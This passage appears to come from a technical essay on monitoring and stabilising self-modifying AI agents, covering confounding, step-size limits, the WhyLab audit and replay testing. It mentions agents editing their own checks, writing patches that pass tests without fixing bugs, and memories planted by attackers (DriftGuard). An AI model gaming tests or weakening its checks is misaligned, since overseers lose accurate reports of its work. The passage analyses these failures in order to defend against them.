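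Errors in measuring the outcome can create an apparent effect without any confounder. If the new version writes patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug, and the tests miss half its failures, the logged failure rate is 10% when the true rate is 20%. The same happens if the evaluator becomes more lenient because a provider updates the judge model or the agent changes its own checks, as one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine did. If complete transcripts survive, the company can rescore both months with a single, unchanged evaluator. This corrects for a change of evaluator, but not for an evaluator that has always missed the kind of failure the new version produces.

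The calculations also assume that the result of one task does not depend on which version handled the others, which is often false for a self-modifying agent. Hasty patches by the old version can create difficult tickets for the new one, making the rewrite look worse than it is, while useful notes the old version left in memory make it look better. Because the new version's success depends partly on the old version's work, no single ratio describes the effect of the new instructions alone.

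The confidence interval is also too narrow if it treats dependent tasks as independent. If all 400 tickets in each month are independent, the interval for the ticket agent's ratio of 2 runs from 1.40 to 2.85, and the E-value for its lower limit is 2.16. If the tickets come in clusters of related work, so that 400 of them carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the lower limit falls to 0.99. The interval then includes a ratio of 1, so the E-value for that limit is 1, and the data are compatible with the rewrite having no effect even without any confounding.

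## Limiting updates so that the agent settles

A self-modifying agent can keep missing its target even if every change it makes is in the right direction. Suppose customers complain about careless patches, so the ticket agent tells itself to test each patch for much longer. Customers then complain about delays, so it cuts testing to almost nothing, and the careless patches return. Both changes respond to a real problem, but both are too large. A gate could reject them, but it might need hundreds or thousands of tickets to judge each one. A limit on the size of each change can be applied without waiting for that evidence, and it also reduces the damage when the agent changes something for a bad reason.

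### Lyapunov functions and overcorrection

Suppose the ideal testing time is 30 minutes per patch and the agent's current setting is wrong by *e* minutes. The agent estimates this error from its logs and corrects a fraction *a* of the estimate. The estimate includes random noise *n*, so the next error is

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − a(eₜ + nₜ) = (1 − a)eₜ − a nₜ

Control engineers study such loops with Lyapunov functions, which Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced in 1892. A Lyapunov function measures distance from a desired state. It is zero in that state, positive everywhere else, and falls with every step. If an engineer can find such a function, the process cannot swing back and forth forever, because returning to an earlier state would increase the distance again.

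The squared error, V = e², is a Lyapunov function for the testing time. Without noise, each update multiplies V by (1 − a)², so V falls whenever *a* is between 0 and 2. If testing is 10 minutes too long and *a* is 0.2, the error shrinks to 8 minutes, then 6.4. If *a* is 1.8, the error also shrinks, but it changes sign each time, to −8 and then +6.4. If *a* is 2.2, the errors are −12, +14.4 and −17.3, because each correction is towards 30 minutes but overshoots by more than the last.

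With noise, V cannot fall at every step. If the noise has variance s² and is independent of earlier errors, the average value of V after the next update is

(1 − a)²V + a²s²

This is smaller than V only while V is above a/(2 − a) times s². The variance of the error therefore settles at a/(2 − a) times the variance of the noise. The table shows the effect when the agent's estimates are typically wrong by 5 minutes.

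| Fraction corrected, *a* | Factor applied to V without noise | Long-run variance, relative to the noise | Typical long-run error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 1.7 minutes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 1.8 | 0.64 | 9 | 15 minutes |
| 2.2 | 1.44 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Correcting 0.2 times the estimated error removes an old error as fast as correcting 1.8 times the estimate, but the larger correction adds 81 times as much variance from noise. An agent that uses the larger correction will often test for less than 15 minutes or more than 45, even though the ideal time never changes.

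Very small corrections also cause problems, because the agent takes longer to correct its errors. An error takes about ten updates to shrink to a tenth of its size when *a* is 0.2, and about 45 when *a* is 0.05. If the ideal testing time also rises by one minute per update, for instance because the codebase is growing, the agent's setting lags behind by 1/*a* minutes on average, which is 5 minutes when *a* is 0.2 and 20 minutes when it is 0.05. With noise of 5 minutes, the overall error is then smallest when *a* is a little under a half.

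### Late feedback

Evidence about a change often arrives after the next one. A customer may reopen a ticket only once the agent has already changed its testing time again. If each correction uses the error from one update earlier, then without noise

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − a eₜ₋₁

When feedback arrives promptly, setting *a* to 1 would remove the error in one step. When feedback arrives late, the same setting turns an error of 10 minutes into the sequence 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, and the cycle repeats forever because the agent keeps correcting an error it has already fixed.

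The squared error is no longer a Lyapunov function, since it can reach zero and then grow again. A suitable function has to include the previous error:

V = eₜ² − eₜeₜ₋₁ + a eₜ₋₁²

Substituting the update rule shows that each step multiplies this V by exactly *a*. If *a* is above 1/4, V is positive unless both errors are zero, so the loop settles if *a* is below 1, cycles if *a* equals 1, and diverges if *a* is above 1. If *a* is 1/4 or less, V can be zero or negative even when the errors are not zero, so it cannot be used to prove that the loop settles, but the error still dies away without oscillating. A delay of one update therefore lowers the limit on *a* from 2 to 1, and a delay of two updates lowers it to about 0.62.

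Late feedback also increases the effect of noise less when corrections are small. The delay raises the long-run variance from 0.11 to 0.14 times the noise variance when *a* is 0.2, but from 0.67 to 2.57 times when *a* is 0.8. WhyLab, the audit of language-model agents described in the next section, includes a damping controller meant to keep an agent's updates out of the unstable range.

### Adaptive controllers under unmodelled dynamics

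Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while they control a machine, are an older kind of self-modifying system. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces their history back to the 1950s, when work began largely with autopilots for aircraft that had to fly in very different conditions. An early method called the MIT rule moved each setting in the direction that reduced the current error fastest. Engineers soon found that it could become unstable when there was a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting. They turned to rules derived from Lyapunov functions, and by the end of the 1970s they had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable.

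These proofs assumed that the engineer knew certain facts about the machine's structure. Real machines have fast vibrations and other responses that simple models leave out, which engineers call unmodelled dynamics. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated a simple machine with one fast, heavily damped response that the controller's model did not include. The controller had to hold the output at a constant level while a steady oscillation, a quarter the size of the target, disturbed the measurements. The output seemed to settle, but one of the controller's settings kept drifting until the whole system became unstable.

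The drift came from the adjustment rule, which changed each setting in proportion to the error multiplied by a measured signal. The disturbance affected both the error and the signal, so their product did not average to zero, and the controller kept adjusting as if its settings were still wrong. A smaller disturbance only delayed the failure. According to Rohrs and colleagues, the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the system take four times as long to become unstable.

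Making the target itself oscillate about 2.6 times a second also caused instability, even without any disturbance. At that frequency the machine's response lagged by half a cycle, so corrections reinforced the error. A slightly larger oscillation at half the frequency caused no instability.

The slow drift is a warning against relying only on small steps. Small steps average out random noise, but they do not remove a persistent bias in the feedback. If the ticket agent's evaluator slightly favours longer patches, a limit on each rewrite will only make the patches grow more slowly. The monitor has to track the agent's settings as well as its results, because the output in the simulation looked normal for a long time.

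Engineers found several remedies. Rohrs and colleagues suggested keeping a backup controller that is known to be stable. In a commentary printed with their paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström explained that some practical systems check whether incoming signals are informative and stop adapting when they are not, a principle he summed up as "don't fit a model to bad data." Another remedy confines each setting to a fixed range, so that drift stops at the boundary. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) used this method on the same example and proved that the system stays bounded for a certain class of unmodelled dynamics. For the ticket agent, the equivalent rule would keep testing time between 10 and 60 minutes, whatever the agent infers from its logs.

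Newer proofs still assume a limit on how much the model leaves out. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives a stability theorem that holds only while unmodelled effects stay below a threshold. A larger neural network may leave out less of the machine's behaviour, but it can also lower the threshold, so a more accurate model does not always make the controller safer.

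### Conservative policy iteration and trust regions

Reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding their actions, has a related problem. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A standard method estimates how good each action is under the current policy, then switches completely to the actions that look best. The estimates are most reliable for situations that the old policy often reaches. The new policy may lead to different situations, and it can then perform much worse than predicted.

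Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed conservative policy iteration in 2002 to deal with this. As *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) describes it, the method mixes the old and new policies instead of replacing one with the other. The agent follows the new policy with probability α and the old one otherwise. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) adds that a suitable choice of α makes the step an improvement in expected value. The guarantee has the form

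gain ≥ αG − α²C

Here G is the gain predicted from a complete switch, and C bounds the harm from reaching unfamiliar situations. This harm occurs only if the agent takes one new action that leads somewhere unfamiliar and another once it is there, so it grows with α². If G is 10 points and C is 50, the largest guaranteed gain is only half a point, when α is 0.1. When α is 0.2, the guaranteed gain is zero, and a complete switch could lose up to 40 points. The guarantee also requires an accurate estimate of G.

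With a single α, updates are equally cautious in every situation. *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in $q^\pi$-realizable MDPs* (2022) describes a method that changes the policy only in situations where there is evidence of a guaranteed improvement. The ticket agent could likewise apply a new rule only to the types of bug where that rule has been shown to help. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) extends the original method to problems with too many situations to list in a table.

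Trust regions limit the change in behaviour more directly. John Schulman and colleagues introduced trust region policy optimisation in 2015. Each update selects the policy with the highest predicted gain among those whose average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old policy stays below a limit, which was 0.01 nats in their experiments. Proximal policy optimisation, a simpler successor from 2017, removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, but larger changes can still occur.

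The ticket agent's rewrite, which moved its tool calls from 70%, 20% and 10% to 50%, 20% and 30%, would far exceed such a limit. The divergence from old to new, the direction that trust region policy optimisation uses, is 0.126 nats. The company can make the change smaller by using the new instructions on a random 23% of tickets and the old ones on the rest. If tickets need similar numbers of calls, the overall shares become about 65%, 20% and 15%, and the divergence falls to 0.01 nats. The company can raise the percentage as results come in. Nobody can write a prompt that is 23% of the way between two others, but splitting the tickets lets the company set the size of the overall change. Customers whose tickets are handled under the new instructions still receive their full effect.

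### Self-revising prompts at Massachusetts General Hospital

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) reports large swings in Pythia, a system that revises its own prompts. Pythia used the language model Llama 3.1 70B to decide whether a clinical note mentioned a symptom, starting with only the symptom's name. After each round, it examined either its missed cases or its false alarms, depending on which needed more work, and rewrote its prompt to fix them.

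The researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used 400 notes that clinicians had labelled, half for developing prompts and half for validation. They ran seven rounds for each of three symptoms: shortness of breath (present in 23% of notes), chest pain (12%) and Long COVID brain fog (3%). They measured sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system detects, and F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances sensitivity against the share of detections that are correct.

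For brain fog, sensitivity on the validation notes swung between 1.0 and 0.0. It was zero in rounds 3 and 6, when the system was still 95% to 97% accurate because almost every note was negative. Cagan and colleagues describe a cycle in which the system tightened its criteria to avoid false alarms, missed real cases as a result, and then overcorrected. This cycle resembles the testing-time loop with *a* close to 2.

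The swing looks large because it rests on so few notes. Judging from the scores, only six validation notes mentioned brain fog, so each missed note lowered sensitivity by 17 points. If the true sensitivity were 50%, an estimate from six cases would typically be wrong by about 20 points. Reducing that error to 5 points would take 100 notes that mention brain fog, or more than 3,000 notes in total at this prevalence.

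Performance also fell for the more common symptoms, but it did not collapse completely. The table gives F1 scores on the validation notes, including scores for a simple method that looks for words from a list that experts compiled.

| Symptom | Round 1 | Round 7 | Guiding agent | Selector agent | Best round in hindsight | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog (3%) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.058 |
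| Chest pain (12%) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Shortness of breath (23%) | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Cagan and colleagues conclude that the problem was worse for rarer symptoms. The swings in sensitivity support this, but the F1 scores only partly support it, because shortness of breath lost 45% of its score and chest pain only 17%.

One of the two remedies tested was a guiding agent that monitored each round and told the system to try a different direction when results stopped improving. For brain fog, this produced the highest F1 score on the development notes, 0.47, but a score of zero on the validation notes. According to Massachusetts General Hospital's account for general readers, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the guiding agent intensified the oscillations. But the paper reports that on the development notes, oscillation fell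 while overfitting increased.

The second remedy, a selector agent, let all seven rounds finish and then picked the prompt with the best F1 score on the development notes. It prevented the collapse, but it picked the first round's prompt for all three symptoms, so it worked by discarding every later revision. For brain fog, the second round's prompt would have scored 0.44 on validation, but the development notes did not reliably indicate this.

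The study shows that self-revision can be unstable, but it does not test whether smaller revisions would let the agent settle, because neither remedy limited the size of a revision. It also suggests that comparing neighbouring versions is not enough to prevent the swings, which occurred even though Pythia's design includes a rule that restores the previous prompt if a revision lowers the F1 score on the development notes.

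### Restoring the instructions without the memory

A company that limits updates may still want to undo one. Tallam's rollback experiment, described at the start, suggests that restoring an agent's instructions does not always restore its behaviour. After he restored the original self-description, 68% of the shift in decisiveness remained, as scored by a judge model. Tallam calls this share the hysteresis ratio, and it depends on which quality the judge rates. It was 94% for thoroughness, which fell from 7.0 to 3.8 and recovered only to 4.0. The judge's rating of how well the agent's behaviour matched its instructions also fell, from 7.0 before the restoration to 3.6 after it.

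A second experiment replaced the judge with a numerical measure, the distance between embeddings of the answers. It collected 240 answers from two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and three repetitions. After the original description was restored, the two models' answers were on average still 78% and 80% as far from the original ones as they had been with the new description and the memories.

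This is weaker evidence of lasting change than it appears. The memories were 50 general technical questions and answers that Tallam had supplied, and he acknowledges that adding any text to a model's input might shift its answers by a similar amount. Neither experiment tested the agent with its description restored and its memory cleared. The second experiment also compared each original answer with itself, which gives a distance of zero, so it does not show how much two runs of an unchanged agent would differ. Tallam plans a larger study with 2,700 answers that adds a condition with cleared memory and another with neutral filler text.

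A proof that an agent settles has to account for the likely role of memory. If a Lyapunov function measures only the distance between the current instruction file and the original, it falls to zero when someone restores the file, whatever the agent then does. The state therefore has to include everything that persists. If the agent's weights stay fixed, the company can save the instructions, memory and tools together and restore them all at once. The model then receives the same input as before, but the agent loses everything useful it learned in the meantime, and its old patches remain in the customers' code.

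### The distance between two prompts

The loop in the worked example has a simple solution because testing time is a number, so the agent can correct 20% of an error measured in minutes. It cannot correct 20% of a bad instruction, and counting changed words does not show how much the instruction's meaning has changed. Removing "never" from "never delete a file without asking" changes one word and reverses the rule, while rewording the whole instruction file might change almost nothing. Likewise, in code, replacing one symbol can make a program skip every test.

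Rewording a prompt can change a model's behaviour even when the meaning stays the same. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) measured how often paraphrasing the prompt changed a model's answer, called the flip rate, on three tasks based on medical records. Prompts with similar accuracy could have very different flip rates, and flip rates fell across the tasks when the search for better prompts also rewarded stability. An agent might therefore be easier to control if it preferred instructions whose effect does not depend on their exact wording, though a change in their meaning could still have a large effect.

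The alternative is to measure distance by behaviour, as trust regions do. Applying the limit then requires running the new version on sample tasks before adopting it, and the limit covers only those kinds of task. A seriously harmful change can also measure as small. For the earlier example of a rewrite that deletes files in one tool call in a thousand, the divergence from old to new is 0.001 nats, a tenth of the limit that Schulman and colleagues used. A company worried about new kinds of action should either prohibit them or measure the divergence from new to old, which is infinite if the new version ever takes an action that the old one never would.

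A proof of stability also applies only to the quantity in its Lyapunov function. Suppose the ticket agent's distance from its goal is measured by the share of tests that its patches fail. That share could fall with every update and settle at zero while the agent learned to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the bugs. The proof would still be correct, even though the agent had settled in a state that nobody wanted. Update limits are most useful for settings that have a numerical scale and a measurable effect, such as testing time, the threshold for passing a ticket to an engineer, or the share of tickets that a new version receives.

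## An audit that combined all three methods

A drift monitor can show that the ticket agent changed without showing why. A sensitivity analysis assesses one effect at a time, and a limit on step size slows good changes as much as bad ones. WhyLab, an anonymous preprint from 2026, combines all three in one audit that runs while an agent modifies itself. It was submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and revised several times. In one revision, a reanalysis of the main result with language models cut the reported benefit by about half.

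### How the three parts fit together

WhyLab's first part is a drift index that, like the divergences described earlier, uses information theory to detect changes in the stream of evaluations. The second is a filter that rejects an update if a fairly weak unmeasured confounder could explain its apparent benefit. The filter combines the sensitivity E-value with limits on partial R², the share of leftover variation that the robustness value is based on. The third is a damping controller that uses a Lyapunov function to limit the size of updates. Nobody can observe an agent's true distance from a good strategy, so the controller uses a measurable substitute.

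The audit was designed for a problem the paper calls cognitive policy oscillation, in which an agent's strategy gets worse because it learns from hallucinated feedback. The ticket agent would have this problem if it rewrote its instructions in response to a test failure that its language model had invented.

An early version of the preprint tested the parts in synthetic environments. The drift index detected changes more reliably within the time available, the filter accepted far fewer fragile results, and the controller had the fewest violations. However, these results do not show that the combination works better than its best part alone.

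The parts also share a weakness because they all depend on the agent's evaluations. If the judge model consistently favours longer patches, a limit on step size only slows the growth in patch length. The other two parts do not help, because the judge's scoring never changes and the apparent benefit is strong. The audit is therefore better suited to erratic feedback than to consistently biased feedback.

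### The map of unstable step sizes

To find out when agents need the audit, the researchers mapped where oscillation occurs, using 384 synthetic conditions and 32 with language models. The important variable was the step size, *h*, which sets how far each update moves the agent's strategy. They found a sharp boundary near *h* = 0.2, with instability above it, and recommend activating the audit only above this boundary. They present the boundary as their main contribution and do not claim that the audit improves every agent.

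The earlier example of testing time helps to explain why false feedback would create such a boundary. Suppose the agent always knows how far its testing time is from the ideal, but with probability *q* it gets the direction wrong. If it corrects a fraction *a* of the error each time, the average squared error is multiplied at every update by

1 − 2a(1 − 2q) + a²

This is below 1 only if *a* is less than 2(1 − 2q). When the direction is always right, the limit is 2, as before. The limit falls to 1 if the direction is wrong a quarter of the time, to 0.2 if it is wrong 45% of the time, and to 0 if it is wrong half the time, which leaves no safe step size.

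This loop is simpler than the ones in WhyLab, but it suggests that the boundary of 0.2 depends on the conditions tested. A company would have to find the boundary for its own agent, which would require knowing how often the agent's feedback is false. If the company knew which feedback was false, it could discard that feedback. Also, more than 90% of the conditions on the map are synthetic.

Pythia, the clinical system that revised its own prompts, also became unstable. But changes to prompts written in ordinary language have no obvious step size, so its results neither support nor contradict a boundary at 0.2.

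### Less oscillation, and no activity on coding tasks

The audit reduced oscillation by 76% in controlled unstable conditions, but a much simpler remedy might do the same. In the testing-time example with random noise, an agent that corrects 1.8 times its estimated error is typically wrong by 15 minutes. Correcting 0.68 times the estimate reduces this to 3.6 minutes, also a 76% improvement, without a drift index or a causal filter. WhyLab may measure oscillation differently, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. A useful test would compare the full audit with a smaller fixed step.

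The study also included 10,500 episodes on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the software issues in SWE-bench. It classed these conditions as stable and correctly predicted that the audit would stay inactive. This is good evidence that the audit rarely interferes with a stable agent, but only if it was free to intervene. If the deployment rule had already switched it off, its inactivity provides no evidence about false alarms. Either way, the audit did not improve performance on the most realistic tasks in the study.

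A follow-up applied the filter more selectively to SWE-bench tasks and found no net gain over the fixed version. Separate runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no regressions (cases where the agent loses something it previously got right) caused by the filter. These runs used Docker, software that isolates programs so they can be tested safely.

### A benefit that shrank on reanalysis

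The best early evidence came from adversarial tasks, which are designed to mislead the agent. The second version of the preprint reported that the filter reduced regressions on these tasks by 44% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The p-value was 0.014, or 0.042 after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies a p-value by the number of comparisons.

For the third version, the authors reanalysed all 20 seeds in pairs, comparing runs with and without the audit that started from the same seed. A seed is a number that sets a program's random choices. The reduction fell to 20.9%, with a p-value of 0.088. They corrected their headline result and noted that it was no longer significant after adjusting for six models. A p-value of 0.088 is above the usual 0.05 threshold even without that adjustment.

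Pairing alone is unlikely to explain why the estimate halved. It usually changes the uncertainty of an average difference but not the difference itself, so the earlier figure may have come from a different set of runs. For example, if half the seeds had produced the 44% reduction and both halves had similar numbers of regressions without the audit, the other half would have shown a slight increase.

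The new result comes from 20 pairs, which are too few to tell whether the filter has an effect. If the true reduction is 20.9% and the runs vary as much as these did, an experiment would need about 55 pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result. It would need more than 80 pairs if it also corrected for testing six models.

The paper then tested the same filter on five other models, using an adversarial task in which the models had to keep track of facts. Regressions fell by 100% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the paper calls this comparison underpowered. Even a fall from one regression to none would be a 100% reduction. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Dolphin-Llama3 8B showed no benefit or did worse with the audit.

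Accuracy fell on all six models. Cohen's *d*, the difference measured in standard deviations, ranged from −0.46 to −1.09, which is usually considered moderate to large. If the audit had no effect and the models' results were independent, accuracy would fall on all six in only about 1 in 64 experiments. The evidence that the audit reduces accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents regressions.

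A filter can easily reduce regressions and lower accuracy at the same time. Suppose an agent has 60 of 100 facts right, and its next updates would correct 20 of the others but introduce 6 regressions, leaving it with 74. A filter that blocks half of each kind lets through 10 corrections and 3 regressions, so the agent ends with 67. That is half as many regressions, but accuracy is seven points lower than without the filter. Rejecting updates by coin toss would have the same effect on average. A fair test would therefore compare the causal filter with one that rejects the same number of updates at random, and the preprint's abstracts report no such comparison.

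### Why one threshold did not suit six models

With the same threshold, the filter rejected between 0.5 and 13.75 updates per trajectory (one complete run through a series of updates), depending on the model. The authors conclude that the main obstacle to using the audit is having to calibrate the threshold for each model.

Some of this variation may arise because the E-value depends on an agent's starting success rate as well as on the size of the improvement. The table shows the E-values for three gains of ten percentage points, calculated from success rates.

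| Success rate before and after | Risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 2 | 3.41 |
| 40% and 50% | 1.25 | 1.81 |
| 80% and 90% | 1.125 | 1.50 |

A filter that requires an E-value of at least 2 would accept the first gain and reject the other two. It would also reject every improvement to an agent that already succeeds more than 75% of the time, because an E-value of 2 corresponds to a risk ratio of 4/3, which such an agent could not reach even with a perfect score. A threshold of 4 lowers this limit to about 44%. Calculating the E-value from failure rates instead removes the limit, but then a drop in failures from 2% to 1% gets the same E-value as a drop from 20% to 10%.

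For a single estimate, setting a minimum E-value is equivalent to setting a minimum risk ratio, so an estimate that passes can still be confounded. The ticket agent's false gain came entirely from easier tickets, yet it had an E-value of 3.41 and a robustness value of 0.13. A filter with minimums of 3 and 0.10 would have accepted the rewrite as robust and rejected a smaller improvement that a randomised experiment had shown to be real.

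### Calibrating to two rejections per run

The fourth version of the preprint adjusts the threshold separately for four of the models, aiming for two rejections per trajectory and keeping the minimum E-value between 0.8 and 4.0. The harm to accuracy shrank on all four models, and the harm from regressions shrank on three. For those three, the abstract gives the change in regressions caused by the audit, where a positive number means more regressions with the audit than without it.

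| Model | Fixed threshold | Calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.80 | +0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Dolphin-Llama3 8B | +0.10 | −0.10 |

Calibration made the audit less harmful, but with GPT-4o-mini the agent still had more regressions than it would have had without an audit. Only the Dolphin-Llama3 agent ended with fewer, and the difference is tiny. If these figures are averages over ten runs, which would fit values in steps of 0.1, its improvement from +0.10 to −0.10 amounts to two regressions across all ten runs.

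Llama 3.1 8B reached the target exactly, rising from 0.5 rejections to 2.0. It was the only model whose regressions did not improve, though its loss of accuracy shrank. Stricter filtering therefore coincided with less harm to accuracy on this model, which is hard to explain if the filter reduces accuracy mainly by blocking useful updates. This could be due to chance, since the third version used only 60 paired seeds across all six models, 20 of them for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

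The target is unrelated to whether an update caused an improvement. Suppose two agents each propose ten updates, and one of the first agent's updates is harmful and eight of the second's are. If the filter rejects exactly two updates from each agent, it will block at least one good update from the first and let through at least six harmful ones from the second. The target could be a reasonable limit on how much the audit interferes, but choosing a sensible threshold requires updates whose true effects are known.

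The lower limit of 0.8 is also odd, because a standard sensitivity E-value is never below 1, even for an effect that lowers a risk. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) reports E-values of 1.32, 1.81 and 1.92 for ratios of 0.94, 0.80 and 0.77 in a study of weight loss and back pain. With the standard definition, any threshold from 0.8 to 1 accepts every update, so only the partial R² part of the filter could reject one. The abstract does not redefine the E-value. If the authors' code calculates something else under that name, the usual interpretation in terms of confounding may not apply.

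This matters most for models that reject many updates. The calibration method is called a ratio-to-target rule, which probably means multiplying the old threshold by the target rate and dividing by the observed rate. For a model with 13.75 rejections per trajectory, that would cut the threshold to about 15% of its old value. A threshold at the maximum of 4.0 would fall to 0.58, which the lower limit would raise to 0.8. Calibration would then have turned off the E-value test for that model, and any reduction in harm would come partly from auditing less.

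A calibrated threshold may also go out of date quickly. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly evaluators influence the preferences of agents that adapt themselves. With GPT-4o, a strong influence fell to zero in about four weeks, which the paper attributes to a change in the model's version. Eight repetitions in June all showed no influence when the agent used symmetric updates, but this was due to the new version, not the update rule. The paper cautions that one case does not establish a general law.

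A company can avoid this problem by keeping a fixed copy of an open-weight model such as Llama 3. But a self-modifying agent also changes its own prompts and memory, so its success rate and the number of updates the filter rejects can drift from their calibrated values even when the model stays the same.

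## Whether controlled replays can replace analysis of logs

WhyLab's filter is meant to detect from an agent's past results whether an update caused an improvement. A company can check this more directly by keeping the versions from before and after the update, giving both the same tasks and comparing the outcomes. Sensitivity analysis developed in epidemiology because doctors can't rerun the same patient under a different treatment. A supporter of replay can argue that agents don't need it, since an experiment removes the confounder whose strength an analyst would otherwise have to guess.

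The opposing view is that a replay only reconstructs the past. In the original run, customers replied to what the agent wrote, and the agent's patches changed the code behind later tickets. Logs record all of this, but a rerun may not reproduce it. The two sides disagree mostly about how often a replay is close enough to the original run to replace analysis of its logs.

### Replaying the ticket agent

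In the earlier example, the ticket agent's success rate rose from 80% to 90% only because easy tickets became more common. Suppose the company saved a copy of its code when each of 400 first-month tickets arrived. It now gives each ticket to both versions of the agent, starting both from the code saved for that ticket. Half the tickets are easy, so both versions resolve 80% on average. On the second month's tickets, both would resolve 90%. The apparent gain disappears in either comparison, even if the company never thought to measure difficulty.

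A single replay won't give the two versions exactly equal scores. With these success rates, two runs on the same ticket end differently 27.5% of the time, even when the same version makes both. On 400 tickets, the 95% interval for the difference between versions is about 5 points either way, which is narrow enough to rule out a ten-point gain but not a three-point one. Running each version five times per ticket would narrow the interval to about 2.3 points for those 400 tickets.

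The comparison is fair only if the rewrite is the one systematic difference between the two sets of runs. The tickets must exclude any the agent studied while drafting the rewrite. Both versions must use the same release of the language model, so the company should alternate between them instead of comparing today's results with scores it saved in March. A single evaluator should score all the work without knowing which version produced it.

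Randomness is harder to control. Starting both versions from the same random seed removes some noise, but once they take different actions they receive different inputs, and the shared seed no longer keeps their random choices aligned. Outputs can also vary when a model's settings appear to rule out randomness. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (Li and Zhu, 2026) set its model to choose the most likely output every time, yet reruns of an unchanged agent disagreed in 10 of 135 comparisons. Repeating runs is therefore more dependable than matching seeds.

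### Run-to-run variation and task order

An agent with a memory carries information from one task to the next, so the order of the tasks can affect the results. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much task order matters for two published memory methods. Agent Workflow Memory stores step-by-step procedures from successful tasks. ReasoningBank stores general lessons from successes and failures, then retrieves the most relevant ones. The agents used the language model GPT-5-mini to operate websites on three benchmarks, with three complete runs per setting.

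The runs varied widely. On 180 tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without a memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. Adding a memory increased the standard deviation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, but three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Even if the true spread were unchanged, the runs with a memory would show at least double the standard deviation by chance in about one comparison in five. With two other language models, the spread increased in only 7 of 12 and 5 of 12 comparisons. The safer conclusion is that variation is large with or without a memory, so one run of each version is weak evidence of a difference between them.

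Task order had a clearer effect. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% without memory to 56.3% in the default order. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the rate fell to 49.8% in one order and 50.7% in another, on average about 4.5 points lower than without memory. The default order tends to put easy tasks first, which may help the agent store sound lessons early. The table shows the success rates for three language models, using the first shuffled order.

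| Language model | No memory | ReasoningBank, default order | ReasoningBank, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6% | 40.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |

The loss is better established than the gain. A test of the gain with GPT-5-mini gave a p-value of 0.23, which fell to 0.07 after the researchers doubled the runs to six. But the loss is not universal. On VisualWebArena, which adds tasks that depend on images, ReasoningBank did slightly better in the shuffled orders than in the default one.

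The paper also lists only one set of results for the agent without a memory. That is a fair reference if every task starts from a freshly reset website, but if earlier tasks leave changes behind, shuffling could lower the score of even an agent without a memory. Memory does account for part of the loss, because giving the memory-writing step more information about the tasks and the environment raised the score in the same shuffled order from 49.8% to 52.7%.

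One episode suggests how order could have this effect. When a map website failed to load, the agent estimated driving distances with a formula for the distance between two points on a sphere, and sometimes got the right answer. It stored this method as a lesson, and the earlier it did so, the more often it used the method later. Evaluator errors can also spread through memory. In another task, the scoring rule rejected the correct answer "$0.00" because the expected answer was "0", and the agent then stored irrelevant advice about checking other accounts. Rescoring the old outputs would correct that task's score but leave the bad advice in memory, so a company would have to rerun the whole sequence.

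Reruns on identical tasks produced both the gain in one order and the loss in the others. To learn what a March rewrite did for its own customers, the company should replay the tickets in the order they arrived. To decide whether to keep the rewrite, it should run both versions on the tickets in several random orders and compare the spread of results as well as the average. One pass through WebArena without a memory cost Ye and colleagues about $25, so three runs in each of three orders would cost only about $225, plus a little for writing and reading memories.

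### Replaying a task with one memory changed

A replay can also test a single item in an agent's memory. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for memories that divert an agent from its task, either because an attacker planted them or because they are misleading. It calls this "memory drift", using "drift" more narrowly than elsewhere in this field to cover only harmful changes.

The agent retrieves four memories before each decision. The researchers save its state at that point and let it continue to the end of the task. They then return to the saved state, have a language model rewrite one memory to remove any harmful instruction while keeping its useful facts, and let the agent continue again from the same seed. Comparing the two runs gives four yes-or-no labels:

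- whether the agent's next action changed
- whether a successful attack disappeared
- whether a policy violation disappeared
- whether a failed task now succeeded

They repeat each comparison three times and keep the majority answer for each label. With four memories, a single decision requires 15 continuations of the task.

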